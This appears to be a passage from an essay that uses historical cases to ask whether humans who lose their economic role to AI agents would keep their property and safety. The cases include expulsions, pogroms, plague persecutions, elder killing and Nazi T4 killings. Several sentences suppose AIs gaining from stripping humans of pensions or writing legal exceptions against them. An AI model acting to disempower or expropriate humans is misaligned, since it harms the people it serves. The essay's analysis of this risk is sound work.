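The nearest real case to Assadi's thought experiment about robbing Alaska comes from the United States in 1942, a country with courts, elections and secure property. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, about two-thirds of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast into camps. Many had days to sell a farm or a shop and took whatever buyers offered. A federal commission later estimated their losses of income and property at $149 million to $370 million in 1945 dollars. The government paid about $37 million in compensation under a 1948 law, and in 1988 Congress awarded $20,000 to each survivor.

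Other Americans did not lose confidence in their own property. Share prices reached their wartime low in April 1942, while the government was removing Japanese Americans, and then rose for four years. The rise was mainly due to the war and the industrial boom, but a serious loss of trust should still have shown in prices. Some people did foresee a wider danger. When the Supreme Court upheld the policy in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), Justice Robert Jackson warned in his dissent that the principle it had accepted would lie about "like a loaded weapon". In 1954 and 1955, according to Good Authority, the government expelled Mexican Americans with US citizenship along with Mexican migrants. White property owners still had little reason to worry.

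The case differs from Alaska in some respects. The government never formally confiscated most of the property, the country was at war, and owners could tell themselves that the measures were temporary. A permanent seizure in peacetime might have alarmed more people.

Economic usefulness did much to protect Japanese Americans in Hawaii. They lived far closer to the fighting than those in California, but they were over a third of the population and the islands could not run without their labour. The authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of them. In California, Japanese Americans were less than 2% of the population, and many competed with white farmers. A spokesman for vegetable growers in Salinas told the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1942 that his members wanted the Japanese gone for selfish reasons.

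### Mass expulsions since 1900

*Why Do Mass Expulsions Still Happen?* (Garrity 2023) lists 139 mass expulsions by governments between 1900 and 2020, which drove out more than 30 million people. Between nine and twelve million of these were Germans expelled from Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary after the Second World War. Governments have carried out about 1.6 expulsions a year over the past fifty years, more than the average for the whole period. Dictatorships carried out 37% of them, democracies 17%, and governments that mixed democratic and authoritarian features the rest.

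Garrity (2022), in *Disorderly And Inhumane*, sorts the motives into four clusters:

- fear that a group will help a foreign enemy
- resentment of a group that prospered under colonial rule
- hostility to immigrants
- reprisal against a group linked to a rebellion.

She finds that many expulsions target groups that governments regard as an economic threat, even in peacetime.

Garrity reports that expelling states often suffer economically afterwards. This fits both explanations, since most of the victims did useful work. Repeat expulsions are more informative. Governments that expel people more than once often expel the same group, as the Dominican Republic did with Haitians in 1991, 1996, 1999 and 2015, and Myanmar with the Rohingya in 1978, 1991–92, 2012–13 and 2016–18. Someone outside the group could reasonably conclude from this history that the government would leave other people alone.

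Czechoslovakia confiscated the property of some three million Germans in 1945, and within a few years Czech and Slovak owners had lost their factories and much of their farmland too. This is weak evidence that the first seizure led to the later ones, because the Communists who took power in 1948 did the same things as Communists in Bulgaria, which had no comparable expulsion of Germans. The confiscation may still have helped the Communists politically, because their officials handed out much of the Germans' land and the party won many votes from the new owners.

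Garrity also examined governments that had a motive to expel a group and did not. These cases matter most for the shared-law view because the governments might have held back for fear of alarming other property owners. In four paired comparisons, she found that the main restraints came from the government's foreign allies, the target group's homeland and the international community. Four pairs is a small sample, and she relied heavily on the archives of refugee agencies, the Red Cross and the League of Nations, which are more likely to include a foreign protest than the worries of local shopkeepers. But if fear among other owners had often stopped expulsions, it should have been among the main restraints in at least some of these cases.

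## What happened to minorities that lost their economic role

Most victims of these expulsions and seizures were still doing useful work when they lost their property. A dispensable minority has more in common with a group that lost its specialised economic role but went on living in the same towns. Economists have studied such losses in India's old ports, where Europeans took over the trade of Muslim merchants, and in Germany, where Christians took up lending alongside Jews. They have also studied cases in which plague, failed harvests or revolution suddenly changed how useful Jewish traders and lenders were to their neighbours.

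### Muslim traders in India's medieval ports

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated shipping between India and the Middle East. Pilgrims to Mecca traded along the way, and their gathering in Mecca grew into the world's largest textile market, which Hindus could not attend. The Portuguese found a sea route to India in 1498, the Dutch and English followed, and by the early eighteenth century Muslims had lost their dominance.

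Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, asked whether the towns that had depended on this trade were still more peaceful long after it ended. He identified 59 medieval ports that still existed as towns in 1901 and used newspapers and official records to count Hindu–Muslim riots there and elsewhere.

| Towns, 1850–1950 | Share with any riot | Riots per town |
|---|---|---|
| 59 medieval ports | 10% | 0.14 |
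| 476 towns that were not medieval ports | 42% | 1.12 |
| 53 towns with a natural harbour that never became medieval ports | 17% | 0.93 |

The gap between the ports and the other harbour towns is smaller than it looks. The spread of the figures implies that one of the other towns had 40 of the 49 riots in the bottom row, and that the remaining 52 averaged 0.17 each.

Jha then compared towns with similar geography and political history and found that medieval ports had about one-fifth as many riots as other towns and were roughly 25 percentage points less likely to have had any. The ports were also poorer and had slightly larger Muslim populations, both of which researchers usually associate with more violence.

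Muslim traders might have chosen towns where people were already tolerant. To account for this, Jha used natural inlets, which sheltered medieval ships from monsoon storms. About 81% of the ports lay near one. An inlet is unlikely to make people more tolerant, so he estimated the effect of trade using only the variation in medieval trade that inlets could explain. The results pointed the same way but were very imprecise. His six estimates put the chance of any riot between 24 and 66 percentage points lower in medieval ports, and only one was statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level. The estimates for the number of riots were somewhat clearer.

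Silt had closed thirteen of the medieval ports to overseas shipping by 1901, yet in most of Jha's comparisons these towns were still 20 to 27 percentage points less likely than other towns to have had a riot. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than the rest. Continuing sea trade therefore can't explain the peace in the medieval ports, although thirteen towns is a very small sample.

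### How the peace outlasted the trade

Jha credits local organisations and customs that grew up around the trade. In Surat, a port in Gujarat, one of the main Muslim communities was the Bohras, whose ancestors converted from Hinduism in the eleventh century. Their spiritual leader has a say in what work members do. One Bohra told the anthropologist Jonah Blank that his brother in Mombasa could not switch from selling hardware to selling food because the leader had refused permission. Bohras often chose trades that caste Hindus avoided, such as hardware and leather, so they took few customers from their neighbours. They also paid for clinics that treated non-Bohras and sent relief to people of any religion after disasters.

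Other ports had merchant guilds and mixed organisations that arranged boycotts and petitions when someone powerful threatened members of one religion. Hindus and Muslims also set up businesses together. It helped that any Muslim could follow the pilgrim routes and start trading, because competition among Muslims kept prices down and left more of the gains to Hindu customers. By contrast, Chinese merchants in Indonesia and South Asians in East Africa traded through family networks that outsiders could not easily join, so they kept more of the profit and were more tempting to rob.

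The goodwill could extend to Bohras without extending to other Muslims. A Bohra in Surat told Jha that the residents of a block of flats in a mostly non-Muslim area had refused to rent to him because he was Muslim, then welcomed him when he explained that he was a Bohra.

In a 2005 survey of 14,820 urban households, Muslims made up about 18% of the urban population in districts governed from a former medieval port, but close to 40% of small traders and 26% of people in organised business. Muslims in other cities were more often labourers and artisans. In the port districts, Muslims were about as wealthy as their neighbours, and the share who complained of serious local conflict was about seven percentage points lower than among Muslims in other cities. They were as willing as non-Muslims to have their children vaccinated against polio, while Muslims elsewhere refused more often because of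 a rumour that the vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslim boys.

These Muslims had lost their hold on overseas trade but still did work that complemented their neighbours'. The survey covers districts, not individual towns, and it can't show whether useful work kept the peace or peace made it easier for Muslims to run shops.

### Courts, caravans and competition

Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims had competed in the Middle Ages turned out very differently. A Muslim ruler founded Ahmedabad, less than 140 miles from Surat, as the capital of Gujarat in 1411. Its Hindu and Muslim weavers depended on orders from the court and the people around it. They lived in 356 walled enclosures and barred the gates at night. Hindus and Muslims were already rioting in the city in 1646. In 2002 Ahmedabad had 24 days of riots in which more than 324 people died, although Muslims made up almost the same share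 of the population as in Surat.

Jha found the same pattern across India. Towns where the Mughal emperors had minted coins, a sign of wealth and patronage, had about twice as many riots as similar towns. The difference shrank and became statistically uncertain when he compared towns within the same province. Towns on inland trade routes were also more prone to riots. Hindus could copy Muslim trade on land, but not across an ocean, by dividing a long route into short stages, each run by a local merchant.

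Two of the three peaceful cities in Varshney's comparison of peaceful and violent cities, Calicut and Surat, had been medieval ports, and all three violent ones had been centres of Muslim patronage. The mixed clubs he credited with keeping the peace may have grown out of much older trading relationships.

### Why the difference narrowed

Between 1950 and 1995, the old ports had about half as many riots as similar towns, compared with one-fifth as many before. The gap narrowed partly because many of the other towns had driven out many of their Muslims during the Partition of 1947, which displaced 17.9 million people, and so had fewer left to attack. Jha found that towns with larger Muslim departures had fewer riots afterwards, while those that took in more Hindu and Sikh refugees had more.

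The ports also became more violent. By 1995 most had had at least one riot, and several had their first after 1980. Jha suggests as causes Gulf money for religious schools less adapted to local traditions, the rise of the Hindu nationalist BJP, and weaker competition between parties in the states where the ports lay. He did not test these explanations separately. The ports still had about half as many riots as other towns after 1980.

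The ports' advantage was greatest where governments had the least reason to protect Muslims. Before 1950, a port's chance of a riot was a further eight percentage points lower for each century less that Muslims had ruled there. During the 2002 violence in Gujarat, when the state government was widely seen as complicit, the old ports were 25 percentage points less likely than similar towns to have riots. Voters in the ports also punished the BJP, whose vote share fell by 6.8 percentage points relative to other towns in the same districts. Local institutions therefore seem to have provided some of the protection that the state failed to give.

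### Jewish lenders after the Reformation

German Jews had a strong position as moneylenders because the Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest and Jews were more likely to be able to read. They lost both advantages over their neighbours in the regions that became Protestant after 1517. Becker and Pascali found that persecutions and anti-Jewish publications then became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones, especially in cities where Jews had already been lenders. *Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) reports that the rise was also larger in cities where trade had been important before the Reformation. The regional differences that followed were linked to patterns of antisemitism as late as the end of the nineteenth century.

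The rise in persecution in Protestant areas is relative to Catholic areas. If persecution fell from 10% of cities to 4% in Catholic areas and from 10% to 7% in Protestant ones, the method would count this as a rise of three percentage points in Protestant areas. The finding is that Jews in Protestant areas became less safe than they would have been had their region stayed Catholic, which could be true even if attacks fell overall.

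Religion could also explain part of the change. In *On the Jews and Their Lies* (1543), Martin Luther called for synagogues to be burned, and Protestant preachers spread his ideas. The change was larger in lending towns, which points to an economic cause, but a sermon against usury would also have angered people more if they owed money to a Jewish neighbour.

Jha describes a similar loss in Spain, where rulers had relied on educated Jews as administrators. As many Jews converted to Christianity, often under threat, the crown gained Christian officials with the same skills. Jha thinks this helped bring about the expulsion of 1492.

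### Blame and need during the Black Death

The plague of 1347–52 killed about 40% of Europe's population. Rumours spread that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells, and torturers extracted confessions. At the same time, trade and credit were collapsing, so a town that killed or expelled its Jews lost lenders and merchants when it most needed them.

Jedwab and colleagues studied all 124 towns in western Europe for which they could find both a Jewish community and an estimate of plague deaths. In 58 of them, people attacked or expelled the Jews, and in 19 they killed the whole community. But persecution was less likely where more people had died. In the simplest version of their estimate,

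chance of persecution = 83% − 0.9 × (percentage of the town killed by plague).

Towns with higher mortality were less likely to persecute their Jews. The chance of persecution was 65% in a town where 20% of the people died and 29% in one where 60% died.

The chance of persecution rose to about 80% as plague mortality approached 16%, then fell almost to zero where 80% had died. Jedwab and colleagues argue that as the plague gets worse, people both blame the minority more and need it more, and that they persecute it when the blame is greater than the need.

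An invented example shows how this can make persecution rise and then fall as plague deaths increase. Suppose a town persecutes its Jews when the blame they receive exceeds the value of their services. Without plague, blame is zero and the services are worth 20. With plague, blame is 30 plus half a point for each percent of the town that dies, and the services are worth 20 plus one point for each percent. At 10% mortality, blame is 35 and the services are worth 30, so the town persecutes them. At 40%, blame is 50 and the services are worth 60, so it doesn't. If the town had no use for their work, nothing in this calculation would offset the blame at any death rate.

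How hard the plague hit a town depended heavily on chance. It killed 60% of people in Venice but 15% in Milan, and larger or better-connected towns did not lose a larger share of their people. Some other feature of the towns is therefore unlikely to explain both the deaths and the persecutions. Jedwab and colleagues still found fewer persecutions in towns with more deaths after leaving out the worst-hit quarter, where survivors might have been too few or too sick to organise a massacre. Seeing Jews die of the plague also doesn't seem to have stopped people from blaming them, since 42 of the 58 persecutions came after Pope Clement VI pointed out in September 1348 that Jews were dying too.

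Some of the mortality figures are rough. Where a chronicler described deaths only as "high", for example, the researchers entered 50%. They got similar results without such estimates, but mortality accounts for only about 12% of the variation between towns in whether a persecution took place.

### Lenders and traders in plague towns

Jedwab and colleagues also tested whether blaming Jews and needing them economically mattered more in some towns than others. Higher mortality gave Jews no protection near Chillon, the Swiss castle where the well-poisoning story began, or in towns that the plague first reached around Easter, when Christians traditionally blamed Jews for the death of Jesus. As deaths rose, persecution fell more steeply in large towns, in towns where trade routes crossed and in towns where Jews lent money. The researchers conclude that Jews were safer where their economic role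 was important.

Their estimates support this better for trade than for lending. The lending towns started at a much higher risk, so a steeper fall in risk did not necessarily make them safer than other towns. The table shows how each kind of town differed from the rest, calculated from the rounded estimates.

| Kind of town | 20% mortality | 40% mortality | 60% mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews lent money | +44 points | +28 points | +12 points |
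| Crossing of medieval trade routes | +10 points | −8 points | −26 points |
| Among the largest tenth | +17 points | −9 points | −35 points |

At typical death rates, towns at trade crossings and the largest towns were somewhat less likely than others to persecute their Jews. Towns where Jews lent money were more likely to do so at death rates below about 75%. These figures are imprecise, especially for trade crossings. The lending data come mainly from an encyclopedia whose entries vary widely in length, and longer entries are more likely to mention both moneylending and a massacre. This could make lending look more dangerous than it was.

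Strasbourg's city council valued the Jews as merchants and moneylenders and refused to kill them on hearsay. Guild members who saw them as competitors helped overthrow the council in 1349, and the new government destroyed the Jewish community almost at once. According to the chronicler Jakob Twinger von Königshofen, it cancelled the debts owed to Jews and divided their cash among the craftsmen. Regensburg's Jews, who lent on a large scale to princes as well as merchants, survived the plague years, and the city prospered by taking in rich refugees.

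Towns often recognised the value of their Jewish residents only after losing them. Nuremberg let Jews return soon after its massacre of 1349, and other towns offered tax breaks to attract them. The protection that came with high plague mortality was brief. It was only half as strong in the rest of the fourteenth century, and there was no sign of it in the next 150 years.

### How a useful creditor comes to be in danger

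The Russian Empire confined most of its Jews to the Pale of Settlement, a region stretching from Lithuania to the Black Sea, and barred them from farming in most of it. In 1897 Jews were 11% of the Pale's population but 92% of its grain traders and 37% of its moneylenders. They did not compete with the peasants around them, so by Jha's reasoning they should have been fairly safe.

In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (2020), Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya collected records of 638 pogroms in the Pale between 1800 and 1927, most of them in three waves beginning in 1881, 1903 and 1917. They divided the region into 576 squares and used temperature records to identify years of failed harvests and high grain prices. They checked which of these years coincided with political turmoil, such as an assassination, a military defeat or a revolution.

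Pogroms were most likely where a bad harvest coincided with political turmoil and Jews controlled local lending and grain trading. Over the whole period, a square had an average chance of about 0.5% of a pogrom in any one year, and almost all of this risk fell in the three waves. When turmoil coincided with a failed local harvest and high grain prices, the chance was 12.5% if all the lenders and grain traders were Jewish, and close to zero if none of the lenders and only about a sixth of the grain traders were. Turmoil or hunger alone was much less dangerous. The famine of 1891, the empire's worst in the period, happened during political calm and did not lead to pogroms.

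Grosfeld and colleagues attribute this to how lenders treated borrowers who could not pay. In normal times, lenders often forgave or extended debts after a bad harvest to keep their customers, which gave peasants a kind of insurance. Grain traders did the same by letting buyers pay later when prices were high.

Suppose a peasant owes 10 after a failed harvest and has only a cow worth 6. If the lender waits, he can expect to earn 2 a year from this customer. With a discount factor of 0.9, those earnings are worth 18 today, so he leaves the cow alone. Now suppose a war or revolution means that each year there is only an even chance that the peasant will still be in business. The future earnings are then worth about 1.6, so the lender takes the cow. The peasant loses the insurance that the lender's patience gave him in the year he most needs it. He also has less reason to spare the lender, because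 he can no longer count on borrowing from him again.

Russian courts enforced credit contracts fairly well before 1917, so lenders could call in the police to collect. A shared legal system therefore protected lenders' claims but also made lenders more threatening to debtors who could not pay.

Other evidence fits this account. Jews who traded in goods unrelated to farming faced no similar rise in pogroms, although peasants disliked Jewish merchants in general. The danger was also smaller where farmers grew more wheat for sale, perhaps because they had reserves and needed less credit. Weak policing does not explain the first two waves well, since in 1881 the authorities arrested 3,675 people for taking part in pogroms and put 2,359 on trial. But after the state collapsed in 1917, pogroms also became more closely linked to the number of Jews in a place, whatever their work.

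Jews did not become lenders in random places, so the places where they did may have differed in other ways. Grosfeld and colleagues accounted for earlier anti-Jewish violence and hostile books, and compared neighbouring squares with similar levels of urbanisation. The differences remained, at about 2 to 4 points. But their data on occupations came from an 1897 census, taken after the first wave, and they had no records of individual loans. Turmoil also brought rumours, including one in 1881 that Jews had murdered the tsar. Hungry people who believed this might have attacked whoever sold grain or collected debts, even if no lender had changed his behaviour.

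### Replacement, debt and time

Differences in who took over the minority's work may help reconcile these results. In India's ports, Dutch and English companies took over the trade with Arabia, so a Hindu shopkeeper who drove out a Muslim merchant would not have gained that trade. In Protestant Germany, Christian lenders stood to gain every customer a Jewish lender lost. A minority may therefore be safer when distant competitors make it obsolete than when its neighbours learn its trade.

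Debt can endanger even a minority that nobody can replace. Killing a lender ends future loans, just as killing a merchant ends future trade, but it may also free the killer from a debt. The more the lender has helped in the past, the larger this debt is likely to be. For a borrower who expects to need another loan, future loans can be worth more than escaping the debt, and in the Pale they usually were. People who live on interest from old loans and make no new ones would face the same danger without this protection.

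Local institutions may also explain why the Indian ports stayed peaceful after they lost their trade. Hindus and Muslims there had close to a thousand years to build guilds, partnerships and customs that divided the gains. Time alone was not enough, since some of the Jewish communities attacked in Europe dated from Roman times. Jedwab and colleagues found that high mortality gave Jews no protection in towns where they had arrived within the previous five years. But a synagogue, cemetery or Jewish quarter, all signs of an established community, made no difference. Jews had built these institutions for themselves, while the ports also had organisations in which both groups had a stake. The Pale had a shared custom of forgiving debts, but it worked only while both sides expected to do business again.

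With only four settings, other explanations could fit just as well. India's colonial rulers, German princes and Russian tsars differed in many ways unrelated to trade. The comparisons within each study are stronger evidence, particularly the contrast between India's sea ports and its inland trading towns.

Local peace also depended on the wider state. Jha compares the Ottoman port of Salonica to Surat because Jewish refugees from Spain brought it valuable trading links and lived there peacefully for some four centuries. In 1943 the German occupiers deported nearly all of the city's Jews to Auschwitz. Jha also says Ismaili Muslims in East Africa won unusual tolerance by funding public services and refusing to pay political bribes, but Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Ismailis along with other Asians.

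None of these minorities became wholly unproductive. Muslims in the old ports moved into shops and workshops, and Jews in Protestant Germany still lent money and traded, in competition with new rivals. The plague made Jewish lenders and merchants more necessary, and peasants in the Pale depended on Jewish middlemen even in the years when peasants attacked Jews. The 2005 Indian survey had a category for households living on pensions or rent, but Jha does not report separately how much conflict those households faced.

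## How people who cannot work fare among their own

Many retired people do no work, and in rich democracies hardly anyone proposes to take what they own. They belong to the same families as the people who support them and live under the same laws. Hanson and Patel both compare future humans to retirees for this reason. But the comparison is reassuring only if whatever protects retirees would also protect humans among AIs.

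### Why workers support the retired

In the United States, Social Security, the public pension system, paid out $1.60 trillion in 2025, about 5% of national output. The Social Security Administration (2026) reports that 70 million people received benefits, including disabled workers and the families of workers who had died. It also reports that 185 million people paid the tax that funds most of the benefits. The payments came to about $23,000 for each recipient and $8,600 for each worker who paid the tax.

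Workers accept this partly because older people vote. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans voted in 2024?*, 74.7% of citizens aged 65 or over voted in the 2024 election, against 65.3% of all adult citizens. This group made up just under a quarter of adult citizens, so it cast about 28% of the votes. In 1981, when President Reagan proposed cutting benefits for people who retired early, the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the idea.

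Older people also own homes, shares and savings under the same rules as everyone else, and those rules do not require an owner to have a job. Americans aged 70 and over hold about 30% of household wealth. Public pensions are less secure. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid into Social Security for nineteen years, but the government stopped his pension after deporting him in 1956 for having once been a Communist. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), ruling that workers have no property right in their future benefits.

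A third protection is that most retired people have relatives who work. If the government stopped paying pensions, many workers would have to spend much of what they saved in tax on supporting their parents.

Workers also expect to grow old. Suppose a worker pays $8,600 a year until 65 and then receives $23,000 a year for twenty years. At a discount rate of 5%, the taxes and pension still to come have these values today:

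| Worker's age | Taxes still to pay | Pension still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $148,000 | $41,000 |
| 35 | $132,000 | $66,000 |
| 45 | $107,000 | $108,000 |
| 55 | $66,000 | $176,000 |
| 65 | $0 | $287,000 |

On these figures, abolishing both the tax and the pension would benefit workers under 45 and hurt older workers. People over 45 cast well over half the votes, so pensioners don't have to defend their pensions alone. Workers expect to retire themselves, which may also explain why they don't resent pensioners the way French peasants resented nobles who had stopped governing.

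Retirees have all four protections, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. Children are a useful comparison because they have working relatives too, but they can't vote and workers will not become children again. In 1959 about 35% of older Americans were poor, compared with 27% of children. By 2023 the official rates were about 10% for older Americans and 15% for children. The reversal suggests that votes or workers' self-interest helped the old, although a measure that also counts medical bills and tax credits shows almost no gap.

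American pensioners have so far mostly had to stop Congress from cutting their benefits, but soon they will need Congress to pass a law to prevent a cut. The retirement trust fund will run out by 2032, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Social Security Will Be Depleted By 2032*, and benefits would then fall by 22% unless the law changes.

Of the four protections, only general property law could apply to humans among AIs without much change, and only if AIs lived under the same law and couldn't easily write an exception into it. Votes would help as long as elections decided who commanded the police and AIs didn't outvote humans. AIs have no human parents to support, and humans' own children would be out of work too. An AI also never becomes an elderly human, so its pension in the table above would be zero at every age, and it would gain from abolishing human pensions at any time.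 Assadi's substitute, that AIs expect to become obsolete themselves, works only if they think the rule for humans will later apply to them.

### The frail old in poor societies

Even humans, who can expect to grow old themselves, have not always protected people too old to work. The Aché of Paraguay lived as nomadic hunter-gatherers. The BBC's *What happens when we're too old to be 'useful'?* describes how Aché men killed old women who could no longer help with chores and childcare. They sent old men away for good, so the men who did the killing could expect to be exiled in their own old age.

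Simmons's *Aging in Primitive Societies* draws on a survey of 71 peoples and cites reports that nearly a third of them customarily killed the old. Abandonment was also fairly common. Some old people urged their relatives to leave them behind, saying they had done the same to their own parents. A custom that harms the frail can therefore last for generations even though everyone who lives long enough will suffer from it. Each generation is relieved of supporting its parents well before it grows frail itself.

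A separate survey by the anthropologist Anthony Glascock found killing of the old in about a fifth of societies and some unsupportive treatment in 84%. Sokolovsky explains in *Status of Older People* that people in the same society often looked after some old people and hastened the deaths of others. The victims were mostly those who could no longer manage basic tasks, while healthy elders might lead rituals or settle disputes. These figures are rough because many accounts rest on hearsay. Some famous stories, such as the one about Japanese families carrying their old people up mountains to die, are probably legends.

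Simmons thought the old were in most danger when the young no longer needed them. He also thought property gave the old lasting security, because other people enforced an owner's rights even if the owner was weak.

Baker and Jacobsen (2024), in *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly*, turned Simmons's data into numerical scores. Good treatment of old people correlated with the work they did (0.38), the knowledge and advice they gave (0.43) and the offices they held, such as chief or judge (0.36). It had almost no correlation with the extent of private property, trade and money in a society (0.05).

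The last figure doesn't refute Simmons, because a society can have private property while its old people own very little. The other correlations may be too high, because Baker and Jacobsen's work score counted a kind of work as absent when the ethnographer didn't mention it. An ethnographer who wrote more about old people would have recorded more of their work and probably more of the respect they received, even if old people in other societies worked as much and were as respected.

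### Supposed witches in Tanzania

Better evidence on killings within families comes from rural Tanzania. *Poverty and Witch Killing* (Miguel 2005) used interviews with officials in 67 villages to count murders and years of drought or flooding between 1992 and 2002. The officials reported 65 murders of supposed witches and 68 other murders. Among the most recent witch victims in each village, 96% were women, 98% had relatives in the village and 87% lived with other people. Their average age was 58, while national life expectancy was 51.

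Drought or flooding lowered a village's average income by about a quarter. The estimates imply about one witch murder a year for every thirteen villages in ordinary years, and one for every six in years of drought or flooding. Other murders didn't increase, so a general breakdown of order is an unlikely explanation.

People in the area also blame witches for disease, but Miguel found no rise in witch murders during epidemics, which didn't reduce incomes. This suggests that families weren't just looking for someone to blame, and he concludes that the loss of income was a key cause of the killings. When he allows for events that affected the whole district in the same year, however, the estimated increase shrinks by about a third and could be due to chance. The extra killings were also concentrated in villages where more people followed traditional religions, so poverty can't be the only cause.

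Men and women over 50 were about equal in number, but men held nearly all the political posts. Most older men sat on the elders' council, which organised village patrols and was involved in some of the attacks on supposed witches. Women usually moved to their husband's village when they married, so they grew old without brothers, cousins or childhood friends nearby. An old woman could have few allies of her own even after sharing a house and a cooking fire with her husband's family for forty years.

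These killings were illegal but hardly ever punished. Police arrested 1,622 people in connection with witch killings in the 1970s and 1980s, and courts convicted seven. Close ties among the villagers made the law harder to enforce, because few witnesses came forward and relatives were often involved in the killings. Most old women were never attacked, however. A woman over 50 had about a 1 in 500 chance each year of being attacked or murdered.

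Miguel suggests giving old women pensions, so that their families would lose money if the women died. Witch killings fell sharply in South Africa's Northern Province after an old-age pension began there in the early 1990s, although much else changed in the country in those years. Land may protect an old person less than a pension does, because the killer might inherit it. Quartz's *Young Kenyans are murdering elderly relatives they claim are witches* describes similar killings in Kenya as a way to shed a burden in hard times, but some Kenyans have also accused elderly relatives of witchcraft to get their land.

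### Daughters and the price of tea

Young children can't support themselves either, and in much of Asia many parents have thought a daughter worth less than a son. Almond, Li and Zhang report in *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* (2018) that while China's economy grew rapidly, the number of boys born for every 100 girls rose from 106 in 1978 to 120 in 2000. If 106 is the natural figure, about 12% of the girls who would otherwise have been born in 2000 were missing.

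In *Missing Women and the Price of Tea in China*, Qian (2008) tested whether girls were more likely to survive where women's work was worth more. Women pick most of China's tea because the bushes are low and the leaves are delicate, while men have an advantage in digging holes for fruit trees and picking the fruit. Reforms after 1978 raised the prices of both crops. Qian compared children born before and after the reforms, in counties that grew tea or fruit and counties that grew neither.

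When women's earnings rose by 10% of an average rural household's income and men's stayed the same, the share of girls among surviving children rose by one percentage point. When men's earnings rose and women's stayed the same, fewer girls survived. A general rise in the value of cash crops, most of which favoured neither sex, made no difference. Few rural families could find out the sex of a fetus at the time, so the differences probably came from neglect or infanticide.

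More girls may have survived because parents valued daughters more when they expected them to earn money, which would support the view that usefulness protects. It may also be that mothers gained more say at home by earning more, which would support the view that power protects. Qian thinks the effects on schooling fit better with mothers having more say. Higher earnings for women kept both boys and girls in school about half a year longer, while higher earnings for men reduced girls' schooling and had no effect on boys'.

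### The killing of disabled people in Nazi Germany

Germany's psychiatric patients were citizens who spoke the same language and went to the same churches as their neighbours, and nearly all had relatives outside the asylum. During the First World War, hunger and disease killed about 70,000 more of them than would have died in peacetime, although the state had no policy of killing them. In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche argued that the state should allow doctors to kill incurable patients, and Hoche complained of what it cost to keep them alive. Nazi schoolbooks later included problems in which pupils calculated how many homes the government could build for the price of an asylum.

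In autumn 1939 Hitler authorised doctors to kill patients they judged incurable. The programme, known as T4 after its address in Berlin, gassed 70,273 people at six sites between January 1940 and August 1941. Its statisticians calculated that the killings would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years, or roughly 3.50 Reichsmarks a day per victim.

T4 chose its victims using forms on which asylums reported what work each patient did and whether relatives visited. The historians Maike Rotzoll and Gerrit Hohendorf and their colleagues later compared the files of victims and survivors, and found that the ability to work was one of the strongest influences on whether a patient survived. T4 killed Jewish patients whether or not they could work.

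T4's guidelines from early 1941 spared many war veterans and urged great restraint with patients whose only illness was senility. Most Germans could imagine growing senile or having a son come home wounded, but few expected to develop schizophrenia. The guidelines therefore suggest that officials were more careful with people whose position other Germans could imagine sharing.

T4 sent families false death certificates but made mistakes, such as naming appendicitis as the cause of death for someone who no longer had an appendix. Relatives complained to asylums and prosecutors, and some took patients home. Theophil Wurm, a Protestant bishop, protested to the interior minister in July 1940, and T4 closed its centre at Grafeneck that December after unrest nearby.

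On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon. He warned that a state that could kill unproductive people could go on to kill invalids, wounded soldiers and anyone who grew old. Assadi expects the same fear of being next to restrain AIs. Copies of the sermon spread across Germany, and on 24 August Hitler ordered T4 to stop gassing patients. Historians disagree about how much the protests mattered, because T4 had already reached its planners' target of about 70,000 deaths.

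Hitler's order to stop the gassing programme didn't end the killing. Doctors went on murdering disabled children, and staff in many asylums starved adult patients or gave them overdoses. An underfed patient's death from pneumonia was much easier to pass off as natural than the disappearance of a busload of patients. Historians put the total killed across German-controlled Europe at 250,000 to 300,000 people. Most of them died outside the gassing programme.

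Relatives could sometimes save a patient. In *Die Belasteten* (2013), the historian Götz Aly argues that officials tended to spare patients whose families visited and asked questions, much as they were wary of the non-Jewish relatives of intermarried Jews. But many patients had spent years in asylums and lost touch with their families, and some families wanted to be free of them. In 1920 Ewald Meltzer, who ran an asylum for disabled children in Saxony and opposed killing them, asked the parents whether they would agree to a painless death for their child. Of the 162 who answered, 119 said yes.

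### Does wealth or a political voice matter more than integration?

Pensioners in America, old women in Tanzania and daughters in China were all closely tied to the people around them, yet they fared very differently. This suggests the hypothesis that among equally integrated people who can't support themselves by working, those with their own income or a say in decisions are safer. The contrast between old men and old women in Tanzania fits this hypothesis. So does a study by the economist Grant Miller (2008), which found that child mortality fell by 8% to 15% after American women gained the vote. The children's family ties hadn't changed, but politicians now had more reason to listen to their mothers.

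Integration still mattered in Germany. T4 took its victims from institutions, so disabled adults who lived with their families were much less likely to be killed. Living at home kept them off the lists and meant someone would notice if they disappeared.

Many people with severe intellectual disabilities in today's rich democracies are an important exception to this pattern. They own almost nothing, will never earn a living and don't vote, but governments pay for their care and courts punish anyone who kills them. They depend on relatives, carers and voters who speak for them, in countries that can easily afford the expense. People without wealth or votes can therefore be safe if enough people with wealth or votes care what happens to them.

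## What carries over to humans among AI agents

At the end of 2026, humans still have most of what endangered minorities lacked. They do most of the world's paid work, own nearly all of its wealth and hold every seat in its parliaments. As humans lose these advantages, the history of minorities becomes relevant to them, and much depends on which advantages they lose first and how quickly.

### How much of the work AI can do

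The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of them in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

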